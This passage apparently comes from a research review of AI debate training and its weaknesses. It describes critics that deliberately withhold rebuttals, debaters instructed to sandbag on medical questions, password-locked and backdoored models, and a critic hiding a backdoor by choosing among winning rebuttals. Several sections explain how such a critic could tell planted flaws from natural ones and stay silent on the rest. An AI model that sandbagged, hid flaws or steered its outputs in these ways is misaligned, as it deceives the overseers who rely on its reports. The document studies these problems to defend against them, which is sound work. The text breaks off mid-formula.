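The variance was largest at c = 0.5 and then fell, while the gap between the locked critic and the control kept growing. The smaller penalty therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, and Brown and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that noise alone mostly changes how fast a model learns, not what it eventually learns.

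However, the noise matters relative to the gain, and that ratio keeps rising as c falls. The number of deferrals needed to estimate the gain with a given relative precision is proportional to (1 − c)/c, which is 1 at c = 0.5 and 9 at c = 0.1. The experiment also stopped every run after the same number of steps, so it measured how fast training progressed. Noise could therefore account for much of the gap by slowing training, even if it doesn't affect where training ends up.

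A judge that gave a constant reward of 1 − c for deferring, without the coin toss, would separate the effect of the noise from that of the average penalty, because it would remove the noise and leave the average unchanged. Brown and colleagues did not test such a judge. In follow-up work that they describe as still in progress, they use an evaluator that never penalises deference on a fixed set of inputs and always behaves the same way on the rest. Recovery is slower with this evaluator too, so noise is not necessary for the delay, but this does not show how much noise contributed in the original experiment. The follow-up evaluator is probably closer to a real judge, whose mistakes tend to recur on the same kinds of question.

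### From deferring to debating

Recovery is easier in this experiment than it would be in self-play. The proposer's weights are fixed and it lies on half of the questions throughout, so the critic always has lies to catch, whereas in self-play it might run out. The critic also doesn't have to build an argument, because the rule-based judges compare its verdict with the truth and ignore its reasoning. In a real debate, the critic has to make the judge understand the flaw.

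A single round also allows no replies, so the proposer cannot explain an objection away and the two debaters cannot settle into a pattern of going easy on each other. Fixing one side can matter a lot. In preliminary runs, DeepMind's team found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, although those runs froze the opposite side from the one fixed here.

The reward also differs from the usual one in debate. Brown and colleagues' critic earns as much for agreeing with a true answer as for exposing a false one. DeepMind's critic earns 1 − r, so it gains by attacking whether the proposer is right or wrong. The 1 − r reward would probably remove plain deference faster, since deferring usually loses. But a critic can stop deferring and still leave out its best argument, and it loses less reward by doing so when the judge is weak. Suppose a judge accepts the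 file-server critic's explanation of the hole 60% of the time and a complaint about missing comments 50% of the time. A critic that makes the complaint instead of explaining the hole loses an average of 0.1 wins per debate, as little as it would lose by deferring under a judge with c = 0.1.

The locked critic also exposes lies far more often than a careful saboteur would. It exposed one health lie in twelve before reinforcement learning began, so even the weakest judge had correct verdicts to reward. Improving the judge would hardly speed the recovery of a critic that exposed one in a million. Brown and colleagues' results therefore apply best to critics with an imperfect habit of deferring, which ordinary fine-tuning could produce by accident. They apply less well to a model that deliberately and consistently withholds rebuttals. Nobody has yet observed a frontier model doing this in debate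 training.

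## Self-play debaters told to underperform on medical questions

In the second experiment by Brown and colleagues, one set of weights plays both debaters, and both learn and can reply. This setup is much closer to real debate training than a single exchange with a fixed liar, and it is probably the closest test so far of whether self-play debate trains away deliberate underperformance. However, the debaters held back because a prompt told them to, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would choose to hold back on its own.

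### Two kinds of question

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, to answer MMLU questions wrongly on every topic. The model learned to argue convincingly for a wrong answer without revealing that the mistake was intentional. Debate training then had to undo this habit while the debaters had a system prompt (standing instructions the model sees before each question) to choose option A on every health question and answer normally on everything else. In some runs this was a direct instruction, and in others it was part of playing a covertly misaligned AI.

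In a made-up example, the targeted question is "Which organ makes insulin?", with the options (A) liver, (B) kidney, (C) pancreas and (D) spleen. The untargeted question is "Which planet is the largest?", with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Neptune. Under the prompt, the debaters should answer "liver" to the first and "Jupiter" to the second. Real MMLU questions are often harder. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, draws its professional medicine questions from US medical licensing exams.

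The proposer states and defends an answer, and the critic rebuts it and gives its own answer. In longer debates, both then read the exchange, reason again and answer again, and each may repeat its earlier answer or switch to its opponent's. The judge is either an answer-key check or a Qwen3 model in one of several sizes. It assigns zero-sum rewards, so if the proposer says that the liver makes insulin, the critic can win by naming the pancreas.

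In each run, 4,588 of the 32,768 debates (about 14%) were on health questions. Every five steps, the team tested the debaters' final answers on new questions, half of them about health.

The training algorithm is a version of REINFORCE that keeps a separate running average of reward for each role. This feature comes from *SPIRAL* (2025), a framework in which one language model plays both sides of zero-sum games. Brown and colleagues also tried variants of GRPO but found the REINFORCE method slightly more stable. The REINFORCE method doesn't compare several attempts at the same question, so training can discourage a losing answer even if the model gives that answer every time.

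The non-health questions serve as the control. The first fine-tuning made the model's answers worse on every topic, so both kinds of question need to recover. If accuracy rose only on the non-health questions, the training would be working but something would be preventing it from improving the health answers, whereas no rise on either kind would mean the training itself was at fault. Health questions might also recover more slowly, so the team trained other debaters without the instruction to underperform.

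Brown and colleagues describe accuracy before debate training as near chance, which is 25% with four options. A model that always answered wrong would score zero, so this one was apparently still giving some right answers that training could reward from the beginning. That makes training much easier to start than it is for the file-server critic, which might mention the security hole one time in a million.

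### Longer debates and slower recovery

The proposer's accuracy recovered towards the original model's level on non-health questions, but recovery was generally much slower on health questions. Adding rounds of debate reduced the recovery slightly on non-health questions and considerably more on health questions. These results are averages over four judges and both versions of the instruction. The shortest "debates" had no rounds, and the proposer answered alone.

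A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice the difference. Suppose accuracy reached 80% on the other questions and only 40% on health. With health making up 14% of questions, overall accuracy would be 74.4%, which could pass for a slightly disappointing run.

The experiment measures whether debaters give correct answers, not how well they argue. If the proposer answers "liver" and the critic answers "pancreas", the critic has made a crude rebuttal but may have explained it badly or not at all. Accuracy can also recover because the proposer stops making mistakes, which leaves the critic with nothing to expose. The results therefore show how readily debaters return to giving correct answers, but not whether they would return to giving their best rebuttals. That is harder to test because rebuttals, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no answer key.

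The effect of extra rounds seems to conflict with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which found that letting the proposer reply improved accuracy when the judge was weak. The weakened judge in that paper needed help to tell good solutions from bad ones. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the choice of judge made little difference to recovery, so the extra rounds may have done little to help the judge while still making learning harder.

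Brown and colleagues take their two experiments as initial evidence that weak judges and late rewards make debate more vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning. The self-play results support only the concern about late rewards. They also acknowledge that debate doesn't have to delay rewards. For example, a research agent might take hundreds of actions before learning whether its method worked, but developers could hold a debate about each action and reward it immediately.

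### Looking for the cause in the transcripts

The debaters agreed less often on health questions, which ruled out collusion, the team's first suspicion. Collusion could have explained the effect of debate length, because each extra round gives the debaters another chance to settle on option A together and turn the judge against whichever of them didn't choose it first. The low agreement also suggests that the debaters followed the instruction poorly, since two debaters that followed it perfectly would have agreed every time.

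The transcripts confirm this. In *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, Brown, Kirch and colleagues go through their five stages to find where the correction failed. The debaters had plenty of opportunities, since every run with the natural mix included health questions. They also made mistakes, often giving away their reasons for choosing a wrong answer.

To find out whether the mistakes lowered the debaters' rewards, the team had a language model label features of many debates without knowing about the instruction to underperform. Debaters tended to get lower rewards when they revealed their reasons, and choosing option A was more strongly associated with penalties than choosing any other wrong answer. The debaters also followed the instruction less as training went on, so the penalties were changing the model. Only generalisation, the last of the five stages,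 remained.

The judge's strength mattered surprisingly little, given how much a weak judge slowed the critic locked to defer on health questions. This is probably because even a small model can penalise a debater that announces why it is choosing a wrong answer. A debater that did not state its reasons would be a harder test, and judge strength might matter again.

Reward sparsity was another possible cause, since each extra round adds text but the debate still gets only one verdict. If a proposer argues for the pancreas in two rounds, switches to the liver in the third and loses, REINFORCE makes all three arguments less likely, including the two good ones. This could account for the slight loss on the other questions, but it probably can't explain the much larger loss on health questions, because those debates had the same number of rounds.

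### Changing the mix of questions

The team tested two explanations for the gap on health questions, using three mixes of questions, each with and without the instruction to underperform. If the debaters were resisting training on health questions, more health questions would not close the gap. If progress on one topic no longer helped with the other, health would lag mainly because it came up less often, and changing the mix would change the result.

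| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (the natural mix) | Health recovered much more slowly than other topics | Both recovered quickly |
| 50% | Both recovered at the same, fairly slow rate | Both recovered quickly |
| None | Health improved very little | Both recovered quickly, with almost complete transfer to health |

The balanced runs are the most informative because the debaters recovered as fast on health questions as on everything else, despite being told to underperform on them. An effective strategy for underperforming should have slowed that recovery. The runs without the instruction rule out that health questions are simply harder to relearn, because a model trained on no health questions recovered on them almost as well as on the questions it had practised.

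A simple formula makes the pattern easier to see. Let n_h be the number of health debates in training, n_o the number of other debates, and t the share of the benefit that carries over from one topic to the other. The effective practice on health is then

n_h + t·n_o.

Without the instruction, t is close to 1, and health benefits from about 32,768 debates whatever the mix. With the instruction, t is close to 0, and health benefits from about 4,588 debates in the natural mix, 16,384 in the balanced mix and almost none in the last. By this estimate, a full run on the natural mix with the instruction gives health only as much practice as the first 72 of a balanced run's 256 steps. The formula treats all debates as equally useful, which they surely aren't, but the overall pattern it gives is right.

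It may also explain why DeepMind's debaters learned to ignore a similar instruction. Their prompt applied to every problem, so every debate gave the proposer practice at ignoring it, and training could not succeed on some other topic without changing the behaviour. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that a proposer training alone under a weakened judge needed about 20% of the run to learn to disregard the instruction.

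Brown and colleagues suggest that longer debates did more harm on health because longer transcripts make the two kinds of debate less alike, which further reduces transfer between them. This is plausible. The comparison of mixes is good evidence that transfer breaks down, but much weaker evidence that extra rounds make the breakdown worse, because each result averages over two debate lengths.

### Generalisation splitting

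Brown and colleagues call this breakdown "generalisation splitting". They define it with two sets of situations, X and Y, and two behaviours, A and B. Here X contains the questions on other topics, such as the one about planets, and Y contains the health questions, such as the one about insulin. Behaviour A is answering correctly, and behaviour B is reasoning about the instruction to underperform and trying to follow it.

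Normally, rewarding the model for the sequence X, …, A also makes Y, …, A more likely, and vice versa. For example, a model that gets better at the planet question also gets better at the insulin question. But if the model starts doing B whenever it sees a health question, the sequence that has to improve becomes Y, …, B, …, A, in which the model thinks about underperforming and still names the pancreas. If training on planet questions doesn't make that sequence more likely, and the model rarely skips B, then training on other questions no longer improves its answers to health questions. Likewise, training on Y, …, B, …, A may not make X, …, A more likely.

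A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. Training on questions about planets makes a correct answer more likely after ordinary reasoning about the question, but it may have little effect after a passage such as "this is a medical question, so I should pick the first option". Brown and colleagues describe the model at that point as being in a different part of its input space, where training has not yet taught it to answer correctly.

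Some of the wrong answers on health are therefore probably not attempts to follow the instruction. The first fine-tuning taught the model to be wrong about everything, and that tendency may still be largely intact after the model has been thinking about underperforming. This would explain why the debaters chose option A less often as training went on but were still slow to recover. Brown and colleagues didn't run the experiment on a model without the initial fine-tuning, so it is unclear how large the deficit would be with the instruction alone.

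The worrying result for debate is that the debaters didn't need to underperform skillfully for the deficit to last. The earlier calculations about the file-server critic assumed that its slips had to be extremely rare. Brown and colleagues' debaters slipped constantly and lost reward for it, but the deficit persisted because health questions came up too rarely for training to remove it. A critic that considered whether a security hole was worth protecting before it reviewed the code might likewise learn little from thousands of debates about ordinary bugs. It would still improve whenever training included such holes, so training can correct this kind of deficit, but slowly.

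### Why a haiku did not have the same effect

To test whether any unusual text before the answer would isolate health questions from the rest, the team had debaters write a haiku before answering each health question normally. The haiku did not have the same effect, even though it made health transcripts look very different from ordinary ones.

Brown and colleagues infer that the answer has to depend on B within the model's processing. When a debater names an organ, its earlier plan to choose option A is directly relevant to what it should write, whereas it can ignore a haiku about autumn. They suspect that the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next, has to treat B as relevant. They say they have no precise way to measure this dependence.

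The haiku and the instruction also differ in that only the instruction asks for a wrong answer. A closer comparison might have the debaters discuss the instruction to choose option A and then explicitly set it aside. If performance on health questions still lagged, thinking about underperforming would be enough to cause the split. Otherwise, the intention to be wrong would be the more likely cause.

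### Sleeper agents and other conditional behaviours

The nearest precedent that Brown and colleagues know of is the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the harmful behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In the debate runs with no health questions, the condition likewise never comes up in training, and the behaviour tied to it survives.

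The debate experiment also shows that transfer can fail even when training includes the condition, and that in balanced runs the failure slows progress on both topics. A prompt was enough to cause this failure, while Hubinger and colleagues had to train their backdoors in. In runs without the instruction, the split between health and other topics disappeared completely.

Despite both results, conditional behaviours do not always last. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a wide range of backdoors in AI agents and found that later fine-tuning erased some, left others partly or fully intact, and rerouted still others. *Conditional misalignment* is less reassuring in one way, because its models picked up conditional behaviours by accident from their training data, so such behaviours may arise without anyone, including the model, planning them.

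In experiments with "inoculation prompts", bad behaviour learned under one prompt mostly stayed there, much as the debaters' good behaviour on other topics did not carry over to the health debates. For *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without that prompt, the models rarely showed the wider misbehaviour that such training can cause. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even prompts about writing secure code brought back some of it.

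*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to bring the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. This fits the idea that the debaters' internal state matters more than how their transcripts look, and it would be consistent with the haiku result. However, the finding is only a correlation, from two behaviours in an older family of Qwen models.

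These studies also suggest another explanation for the debate results. Training on other topics may have taught the model to answer health questions, while the instruction hid the improvement. Brown and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call "generalisation suppression", but have not explored it. A simple test would be to finish training with the instruction in place, then remove the instruction and ask about insulin. If the model answered correctly, a developer could recover the ability by deleting the instruction. This fix would not work if the cause of the underperformance were in the model's weights.

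### Rebalancing without knowing the topic

Balancing the mix removed the gap between health and the other questions. Brown and colleagues do not consider this a realistic fix, because they chose the targeted topic themselves and could sample it as often as they liked. A developer whose model had its own reasons to underperform would first have to discover the topic.

A developer who didn't know which one of MMLU's 57 subjects the model was underperforming on would need about 934,000 debates to give each subject the 16,384 that health received in a balanced run. That is more than 28 times the length of the original run. MMLU's subjects are at least labeled, but a critic's reasons for silence might not match any list of topics. For instance, it might stay silent only about security holes that it expected to be able to use later.

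A rough guess about where a model is holding back might still help. A developer who suspected that a critic was deliberately underreporting security flaws could train it on many more debates about code, even without knowing which flaws it was leaving out. This would help to the extent that the extra debates prompted the same reasoning about holding back. If they contained only bugs that the critic already reported, they would be like the planet questions and wouldn't help.

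To restore the transfer between topics, Brown and colleagues suggest varying the prompts, rephrasing the questions or writing the first lines of the model's reasoning for it, but they have not tested any of these remedies. In a health debate, the reasoning could open with "I will work out which organ makes insulin", in the hope that the model answers without thinking about underperforming. This would help only if the model's answer follows from its written reasoning and the model doesn't return to the instruction to underperform a few sentences later.

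## Training critics on planted and known flaws

Developers who don't know which flaws a critic is leaving out can add flaws of their own. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposes training debaters and critique-writing models "aggressively" to report flaws that people have deliberately inserted or already know about. Developers then have a list of flaws a diligent critic should have found, which they lack in ordinary debate training. If the critic doesn't report one of these flaws, developers can count a miss even if the judge noticed nothing.

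### How the training works

For the file server, an engineer could start with a secure program that decodes each requested name and then checks it. The engineer swaps the two steps and writes a rebuttal that includes the request "%2e%2e%2fpasswords". The proposer then defends the altered program, and the developers reward the critic for pointing out the swap. Because the critic might never do this on its own, the developers first fine-tune it to write the engineer's rebuttal. Once such rebuttals appear often enough in the critic's samples, the developers can switch to reinforcement learning.

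Greenblatt wants training to include flaws in the opponent's arguments as well as in the work under debate. For example, the engineer might add to the proposer's defence the false claim that decoding never changes a name that has passed the check, and train the critic to dispute it. A critic trained only on flawed programs could learn to report bugs but still fail to dispute false arguments.

OpenAI has used planted flaws to train critics outside of debate, and those critics showed no sign of holding back. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked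 several critiques of the altered code, and the rankings set the rewards for reinforcement learning.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Planting flaws may therefore also help the judge compare critiques.

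### What a perfect score on 300 planted flaws shows

Suppose a critic reports all 300 planted flaws in a test. If it misses each flaw independently with probability m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^300. This falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, they would need a perfect score on about 3,000 flaws.

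The test flaws have to be new to the critic. Each report also has to name the actual flaw, because otherwise a critic that complained about everything would get a perfect score. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. The developers should therefore include sound programs in the test and count false alarms too.

The 1% limit applies only to flaws that the critic can't tell from the planted ones. A critic that reports every flaw that looks planted and ignores the rest would also get a perfect score. How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of flaw look. Take an even mix of planted and natural flaws, and let A be the accuracy of the best possible classifier at sorting them. Then

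natural miss rate ≤ planted miss rate + (2A − 1),

because 2A − 1 is the largest difference that any rule for staying silent could make between the two groups.

| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | Highest natural miss rate if the planted miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% |
| 51% | 3% |
| 55% | 11% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% |

The limit weakens quickly as A rises above 50%. If one natural flaw in ten were of a kind that nobody ever plants and the rest were just like the planted ones, the best classifier would be only 55% accurate, yet the critic could stay silent about that entire tenth without failing the test. Developers also can't measure A exactly. The accuracy of any classifier they train is only a minimum for A, and the critic may be better at sorting the flaws than their classifier is.

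### Telling planted flaws from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, but accuracy improved steadily with model size, so planted flaws that pass for natural today may soon be detectable. However, the classifiers had to separate altered code from good code, which a classifier can do just by noticing the bug, without telling whether someone planted it. A better test would use only flawed programs and have the classifier identify which flaws someone had planted.

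Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the bugs contractors had already found in ChatGPT's answers. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Nobody had given it a reason to protect those errors, so training on planted flaws can accidentally teach a critic to leave some kinds of error out. If a critic left out the same kinds of error deliberately, the omission could look like an accident of training.

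Training on planted flaws can still help critics find natural ones. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who checked its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, but CriticGPT had clearly learned to spot more than contractors' edits.

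Developers could make planted flaws more natural by training models to insert them, as McAleese and colleagues suggest. They could also mix in real mistakes that reviewers have found. These occurred naturally, but they are mostly the easier mistakes to find, since reviewers were able to catch them.

Another method forces the critic to comment on more of the program. OpenAI used a search procedure with CriticGPT in which the critic had to begin each comment by quoting part of the code. The procedure sampled 28 critiques and picked one based on its predicted rating and number of comments. This generally improved results on both planted and natural bugs. A critic withholding a rebuttal would sometimes have to quote the line that decodes the file name, but it could still follow the quotation with a trivial remark.

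### Flaws a critic recognises but does not state

If a critic doesn't mention a planted flaw, the developers still don't know whether it failed to see the flaw or chose not to report it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to compare the flaws a model recognises with the flaws it states in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The model writes two answers to a question, and one of them is chosen by each of two methods. The first method chooses the answer that the model itself estimates is less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, people judge how serious the stated flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaws is chosen. The gap between what the model recognises and what it states is measured as the quality of the answers chosen by the first method minus the quality of those chosen by the second.

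Suppose a model writes secure file servers half of the time and always recognises a security hole. Choosing between two programs by the model's own estimates of their security gives a secure one 75% of the time, since both are insecure in a quarter of pairs. If its critiques never mention the hole, choosing by critique is no better than chance and gives a secure program 50% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the critiques mentioned the hole in 60% of insecure programs and never raised a false alarm, the gap would shrink to 10 points.

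Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on summarisation and the logic puzzle 3-SAT, and a negative gap on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summarisation, the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. The researchers had trained each model jointly on judging and critiquing, so any knowledge it used for one task should have been available for the other.

These models had no reason to withhold anything, so a positive gap is not evidence of sandbagging by itself. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might rate a summary poorly because it recognises a careless contractor's writing style, without knowing of a specific flaw. This would widen the gap. Human checking can narrow it, because the person who checks a critique can turn a lucky guess into a correct verdict. Developers would therefore need to compare a suspect critic's gap with that of an ordinary model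 on the same task.

Even then, a small gap would be only weak evidence that the critic isn't hiding flaws. A critic that hides a flaw from the judge may also hide it when asked for a yes-or-no answer, and both measures would then be low. The two measures can also differ when the critic isn't hiding anything. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that training a classifier was not enough to extract a model's knowledge.

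Another possible measure is how much a critic improves after training on planted flaws. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-team game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea on other tasks. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two when it could train them.

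Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the task in question, although the researchers confirmed this for one model only after the game. But an honest model also gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and the team continued to suspect it. One of the sandbaggers gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, whereas the password had restored only 13. So if a critic caught many more flaws after training, that would not prove that it had been withholding them or show how many it had withheld, though developers who only want better criticism may not need to know. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and consider reliable detection an unsolved problem.

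### Getting arguments from elsewhere

The engineer's written rebuttal is off-policy data because the critic did not produce it. Redwood Research suggests other sources of such data for debate. People with AI assistance could write and judge entire debates, or insert a single argument into a debate between two AIs. For example, a security engineer might point out that decoding happens after the check and let the critic work out which request exploits this. Developers could also generate many arguments with a weaker model they trust and use the best one.

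People struggle to write the long reasoning that current models produce before answering, so Greenblatt suggests having people rate or edit parts of it instead. A reviewer could reward the critic for examining the decoder even if the critic never reached the objection. The reviewer could also change "the check looks fine" to "the check runs before decoding" and train the critic on the corrected version.

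Developers could also get rebuttals from a group of varied models by having several models attempt each debate and training all of them on the best rebuttal. Suppose ten critics each review the 4,588 vulnerable programs from the earlier calculations. If nine almost never mention the hole but the tenth mentions it once in a hundred debates, the tenth will mention it about 46 times, and the other nine will train on those rebuttals. If all ten mention it only once in a million debates, the chance that any of them mentions it is below 5%. Redwood Research therefore expects groups to help much less when it is clear to every model which arguments to avoid.

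*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), is the main early test of how well outside examples work. It includes a critique task very similar to planted-flaw training. GPT-4 inserted mistakes into working programs and explained each one, producing 3,726 flawed programs with known criticisms. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write critiques as poor as a 1-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained a password.

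For programming and mathematics, a few good examples recovered nearly all of the hidden ability, and a single example often recovered most of it. Critiques also improved quickly with examples, but levelled off well below the quality the model reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model couldn't closely imitate GPT-4's explanations, since examples from a strong version of the same model worked considerably better. Developers who plant flaws would normally have only human-written explanations, so the critique result is more relevant to debate than the better results on the other tasks.

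Weaker examples were less effective. Training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, usually left the locked models short of their full ability. Jang and colleagues' later locked models returned to normal after training on examples from a smaller model, but they had kept only the better half of those examples.

Without any examples, the success of reinforcement learning depended on the locked model's initial behaviour. It recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and critiques when the locked model produced some correct answers. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated one that rarely solved a problem, and it recovered almost nothing from models locked to produce random text. Training briefly on middling examples first often made reinforcement learning much faster. This supports training on written rebuttals first and with rewards afterwards.

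### Can one forced success spread?

Planted flaws would be far more valuable if training on them also made the critic report other flaws. Reporting a planted flaw could start Greenblatt's cascade, in which each reward for reporting a flaw the critic meant to hide makes it more likely to report others. A critic that wants to protect useful security holes has to report the planted ones and stay silent about the rest, but each report that training forces changes its weights and may lead it to report a flaw it still meant to hide. A group of models would all have to hide the same flaws, and agree on a new set each time training forced them to report one.

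However, the critic may learn only to recognise the cases where silence doesn't work. Redwood Research distinguishes a model's general decision to sandbag from its decision about a particular kind of input, and training on outside examples might change only the second. For instance, a critic might report any hole that looks like an engineer's exercise but keep quiet about holes in real code. It has no memory between debates, so it would have to predict each time whether the developers were likely to have a rebuttal ready. That is difficult in general, but much easier if planted flaws are cruder than natural ones or if the written rebuttals don't resemble the critic's own.

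The password-locked models provide some evidence that improvement spreads. Training on 512 good examples from one area usually restored performance in others, even when each area had its own password. The improvement also carried over between programming and mathematics, but it transferred less evenly between subjects on multiple-choice questions. However, these models had learned a simple rule from ordinary fine-tuning, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may be less prominent within a model and may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

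Greenblatt and his colleagues also looked for a cascade more directly by training locked models on answers better than the locked behaviour but worse than the models' best. If this training had weakened a general habit of underperforming, the models should have done better than the examples, at least for a while. They did so only on mathematics with one source of examples, and the effect was small. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls the follow-up tests with reinforcement learning inconclusive.

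The later auditing game suggests that how far improvement on one task spreads to others depends on how selectively the model underperforms. One sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. A single correct answer to a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Training it on a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its score on the hacking challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined both models more fully and found strong transfer between almost all of Cedar's tasks and almost none between Oak's. A critic that conceals only useful security holes would be more like Oak.

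Generalisation was also split in the self-play debaters told to underperform on medical questions, which is further evidence that the effects of training do not spread easily. That experiment used reinforcement learning instead of written examples and kept the instruction in the prompt throughout, so it does not directly test planted flaws. Brown and colleagues expect examples to work best when developers know the targeted questions well enough to place the examples on or near them.

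On this evidence, developers should not count on training with one kind of flaw to carry over to others. Planting arithmetic errors would probably do little to stop a critic from hiding security holes. Planting many kinds of security hole, in code that looks like the company's own, is much more likely to work.

### Rebuttals that no person could have found

The hardest case is a flaw that no person would ever find but that people could understand once the critic explained it. For example, a file server might have a security hole that appears only when three unrelated components handle the same unusual request. Reviewers could study the code for months without noticing it, yet a judge could confirm it in seconds by sending the request. Since no person would find the flaw, nobody can write a rebuttal exposing it in advance for the critic to imitate.

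Greenblatt thinks planted flaws might still put some pressure on these rebuttals, because the critic can't be sure which flaws people already know about. It might withhold an objection that it considers superhuman and then lose reward because an engineer had planted the flaw. If it protects 100 holes and each has an independent 5% chance of being known, the chance that at least one is known is 99.4%. To keep that chance below 5%, the critic would have to be right about each hole with a probability of about 1,999 in 2,000. It could still do this by protecting only the holes it was surest people didn't know about, and those may be the ones people most need its help to find.

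Developers can also plant flaws that they couldn't have found themselves. An engineer who creates a vulnerability that spans three components knows where it is, even if no colleague would ever discover it. Critics can therefore be trained on flaws that human reviewers would miss. CriticGPT's results show that this is possible to some extent, since contractors often missed bugs that other contractors had inserted. But the engineer still has to think of the flaw, and a strong critic might notice kinds of flaws that nobody has imagined.

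Automatic tests can show that a program is wrong before anyone knows why. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but used little computation for the critiques.

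A stronger critic that withheld its objections might produce the same result. With tests of this kind, developers can reward any critic that names a failing input, but only after it names one. Training against a frozen opponent has the same limitation. Redwood Research notes that the chess model trained on grandmasters' moves may have been superhuman all along. Similarly, a critic that finds every flaw people can plant may detect others that it has never mentioned.

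## The unexploitable search problem and randomized choice among rebuttals

A critic could report every planted flaw and win every debate it should win, yet still serve a hidden purpose, if it has several winning rebuttals and always picks the one that suits that purpose. *Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this the exploitable search problem. It arises whenever many outputs earn nearly the same reward, because a misaligned model can choose among them for its own ends. The paper proposes training the model in a game that pushes it to choose at random.

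### Three flaws that each win the debate

Suppose a file server has three flaws. It crashes on an empty request, it confuses files whose names differ only in capital letters, and it accepts a secret password that opens every folder. The password is a backdoor that the critic is trying to keep. The critic can name only one flaw per debate, and naming any of the three wins the debate.

A critic that is hiding the backdoor names the crash or the capital letters every time, so it wins every debate without revealing the backdoor. If it instead chose uniformly at random among the three, it would name the backdoor in a third of debates. The chance of naming it at least once in ten independent debates about this program would then be 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%.

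The steering critic isn't sandbagging, because it loses no reward. If the backdoor were the program's only flaw, a critic that kept quiet about it would be sandbagging, because it would lose debates it could have won. An exploration guarantee could therefore rule out the silent critic but not the steering one.

Ties are rarely exact. If the judge accepts the rebuttal about the backdoor 99% of the time and each of the other two 97% of the time, a critic that avoids the backdoor gives up an average of 0.02 wins per debate. Whether to call that sandbagging depends on how much lost reward the developers will tolerate.

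Random choice becomes less useful as more rebuttals win. If 100 different complaints would win and only one names the backdoor, a debater choosing uniformly has about a 10% chance of naming it within ten debates, and would need 299 debates to reach 95%. A judge that accepts spurious complaints therefore also makes the debater less likely to name the backdoor, since each spurious complaint that wins is another one the debater might choose instead.

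### The formal problem

Let x be a task drawn from a distribution μ, y an output, and R(x, y) the known reward, between 0 and 1. An agent A produces the output A(x). Finding the best possible outputs is usually infeasible, so Hilton and colleagues compare A with an agent A\* whose average reward is near-optimal. A misaligned agent also has a hidden reward S(x, y). It tries to make the average of S(x, A(x)) as high as possible while keeping

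E[R(x, A(x))] ≥ E[R(x, A\*(x))] − ε,

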